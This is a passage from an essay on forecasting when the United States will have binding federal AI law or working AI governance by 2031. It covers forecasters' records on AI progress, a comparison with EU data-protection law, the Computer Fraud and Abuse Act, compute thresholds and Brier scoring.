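It is unclear how far to trust any of these forecasters on politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people who have best predicted AI succeeded by taking trend lines for capabilities seriously, and that their record on politics is worse. One example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it also forecast that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and those laboratories still compete with each other. AI systems may soon be better forecasters than any of these crowds. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they already equal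 or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. It is not yet clear whether they can handle conditional questions, of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", and the adjustment for accidents is a question of this kind.

### Does AI move too fast for years to matter?

The main objection to forecasting from this record is that AI changes much faster than radio did. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. In February 2026, for example, they wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By April, models could complete three-hour tasks with an 80% success rate, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone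 underestimated it*. The February figure was probably some months old when it was published, but most evidence is also months old by the time it reaches legislators.

Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had expected progress to be slower than it was. Superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, for example, the median answer was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Epoch AI, a research group, found smaller errors when it scored forecasts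 for 2025 alone. The median forecast was nearly exact on one hard mathematics test, about 13 points low on a test of computer use, and 20 points low on Cybench, which measures hacking skill.

Forecasters underestimated AI's progress, but this is a reason to expect AI law earlier than forecast only if faster progress makes lawmakers act faster. Todd scored forecasts of capabilities, AI use and company revenue, but not of laws. The people who underestimated the models were mostly right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP and employment, and RAND's crowd was right about Congress.

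There is some evidence from Europe that it does. *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) compared AI with data protection. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued principles on personal data in 1980, and the EU adopted its directive in 1995. The OECD's principles on AI came in 2019, and the EU's draft law in April 2021. Percy and colleagues cautiously judged that AI regulation was moving about twice as fast, but they were comparing a finished law with a draft. The AI Act entered into force in 2024, so the time from principles to finished law was fifteen years for data protection and five for AI. This is one pair of cases in one jurisdiction, and the people who wrote the AI rules could learn from the data rules. Nothing comparable has happened in Washington. Doubling the American rate on this evidence would raise the forecast from 29% to 50%.

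The objection reduces the forecast's usefulness more than its accuracy. Anyone deciding how far to rely on regulation needs to know what the models will be able to do when it arrives, and "by 2031" leaves that out. Bengio and colleagues give the example of current rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which the threshold doesn't count. The United States could therefore reach working governance on schedule with a law that misses some of the most capable systems.

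The reply to the objection also starts there, because a faster law would not necessarily have been a better one. Dickinson thinks lawmakers should mostly leave new technology to existing general law, such as the rules on fraud, negligence and contract, and let judges adapt it case by case. His main cautionary example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 against hackers who broke into government and other sensitive systems. The Act made it a crime to "exceed authorized access". In 1996 Congress extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet, and soon nearly every desk had one. Some courts then read the Act so broadly that an employee who broke an office policy by checking personal email might have committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court narrowed that reading in 2021, 25 years after the extension, in a case about a police officer who had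 looked up a licence plate for private reasons.

This is a good example of a law that aged badly, though it fits Dickinson's argument less neatly than he suggests. He worries most that detailed rules will become obsolete, and prefers general ones. But the 1986 Act was general, and its vague wording let prosecutors and employers stretch it. The remedy he favours, gradual correction by judges, took a quarter of a century. The threshold for training compute fits his warning about detailed rules much better.

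Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, with the added risk that ineffective early measures may become entrenched. Percy and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know for certain whether early rules helped or hurt AI. They cite early restrictions that may have held back the car industry, but also radioactive drinks that stayed on sale because there were no rules. For a forecaster, this means treating when a law passes and how good it is as separate questions.

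### Recording and scoring the forecast

A forecast for 2031 is of little use unless people can tell in 2031 whether it came true. The RAND question is a good model because it specifies what a law must contain, what will not be enough, and who will decide the cases those criteria don't settle. A common mistake is to combine several predictions in one. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, did this with a prediction about an executive order against state AI laws. Trump signed the order, but the courts had yet to decide whether it was constitutional, so half of the prediction could not be judged.

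Five years is also a long time to wait for feedback, so it helps to record earlier steps along the way. These are the figures for three questions, all from the rates above:

| Question | Closes | From the record alone | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a federal statute set binding rules for general-purpose models? | January 20, 2029 | 10% | 20% |
| The same question | December 5, 2031 | 22% | 41% |
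| Is there working governance? | December 5, 2031 | 22% | 29% |

The usual way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. If there is working governance by the closing date, the adjusted forecast of 29% scores 0.50 and the unadjusted 22% scores 0.61. If there isn't, the adjusted forecast scores 0.08 and the unadjusted one 0.05. Checking whether the adjustments helped requires a record of both forecasts.

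One result will not settle that, since an event with a 29% chance fails to happen about seven times in ten. Asking the same three questions about the European Union, South Korea and a few other places would produce a usable average sooner.

The forecast also has to fall as time passes without a law. If Congress has passed none by December 2027, the same calculation gives a 22% chance of working governance by 2031, because one less year remains. A forecaster who still says 29% then has become more optimistic about Congress and should be able to explain why.
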